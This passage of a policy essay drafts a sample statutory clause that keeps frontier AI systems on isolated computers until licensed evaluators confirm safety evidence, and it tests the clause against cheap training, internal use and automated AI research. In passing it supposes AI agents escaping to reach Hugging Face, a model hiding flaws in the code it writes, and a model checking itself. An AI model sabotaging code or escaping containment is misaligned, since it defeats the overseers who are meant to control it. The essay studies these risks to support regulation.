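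The weaker proposals mostly avoid this choice. The White House Accord is voluntary, so a company that fails an audit can decide for itself what to do. The Great American AI Act draft would require companies to address catastrophic risks, but a safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) complains that the draft does too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

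### A sample clause

The clause below combines the choices that the cases support best. It defines "catastrophe" as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident or a connected series, whereas California's law counts only single incidents.

1. This section applies to any company that spends more than $500 million a year on developing AI. It also applies to any other company if the agency finds that one of its AI systems could cause a catastrophe or help someone cause one.
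2. The company must keep each new system on computers with no connection to any other network until it shows that the system is extremely unlikely to do either.
3. Evaluators whom the agency licenses and assigns must check the company's evidence before the system leaves those computers, and again after any significant change to the system or its access.
4. The agency must publish measures that a company may rely on as evidence. Each measure expires after twelve months unless the agency renews it. No measure protects a company that has reason to know of a danger the measure does not address.
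5. If the evaluators cannot confirm the evidence, the system must stay on those computers.

| Part | Type of provision | Reason for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scope term | A company is easier to define than a model, and the second sentence lets the agency add small firms |
| 2 | Standard, with one prescriptive rule | The standard names a result, and an inspector can check the isolation |
| 3 | Compliance test | The company cannot choose a lenient evaluator |
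| 4 | Limited safe harbour | Companies get definite guidance, but old guidance lapses |
| 5 | Enforcement | Uncertainty delays the system instead of releasing it |

The first test is a sharp fall in the cost of training. Ball expects any expensive capability to become about ten times cheaper within roughly a year. A model that costs $300 million to train today would then cost $3 million in two years, and a company with 40 employees could build it while spending far less than $500 million. The second sentence of part 1 lets the agency add that company, but only once the agency knows about it. If the company puts its model online for anyone to download, the agency may find out on the same day as everyone else, and no order can retrieve the copies. Lowering the spending limit to $3 million would bring in many ordinary software firms and overwhelm the evaluators.

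The clause works better for a model that a company uses only internally. Its duties begin when the system exists, not when the company sells it, so it has no gap like the AI Act's exemption for testing. If OpenAI had kept its agents on truly isolated computers in July, they could not have reached Hugging Face. But a thousand employees might use an isolated model every day and copy the code it writes into products connected to the internet. The clause doesn't make clear whether the system has then left its computers. The model could also hide a flaw in that code. And if the company ignores the rule, the agency may not notice, because part 3 brings in evaluators only when the company wants to move the system.

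AI that does most AI research is the hardest test. Suppose that a company can produce a new generation every four weeks, while evaluators need twelve weeks to check one. By the time they approve the first system, the company has built three more, each with help from the one before. The company has complied throughout, because all of this happened on isolated computers, but the evaluators' methods may be useless for the latest system.

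A sixth part could forbid the company to use a system to develop a more capable one until the evaluators have confirmed the evidence for the existing system. Each generation would then take sixteen weeks instead of four. But this brings back Lorica's problem of definition, since the company's lawyers would argue that fixing errors in training software is ordinary maintenance. The evaluators would also probably need AI to help check so much evidence, and the best AI for that might be the system they were checking.

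In all three tests, the clause relies on someone knowing what evidence would show that a catastrophe is "extremely unlikely". If nobody does, part 5 could keep a system isolated for years after its developer has spent billions of dollars on it. The developer, customers who wanted the product, and politicians who feared losing to China would all press the agency to accept weaker evidence under part 4.
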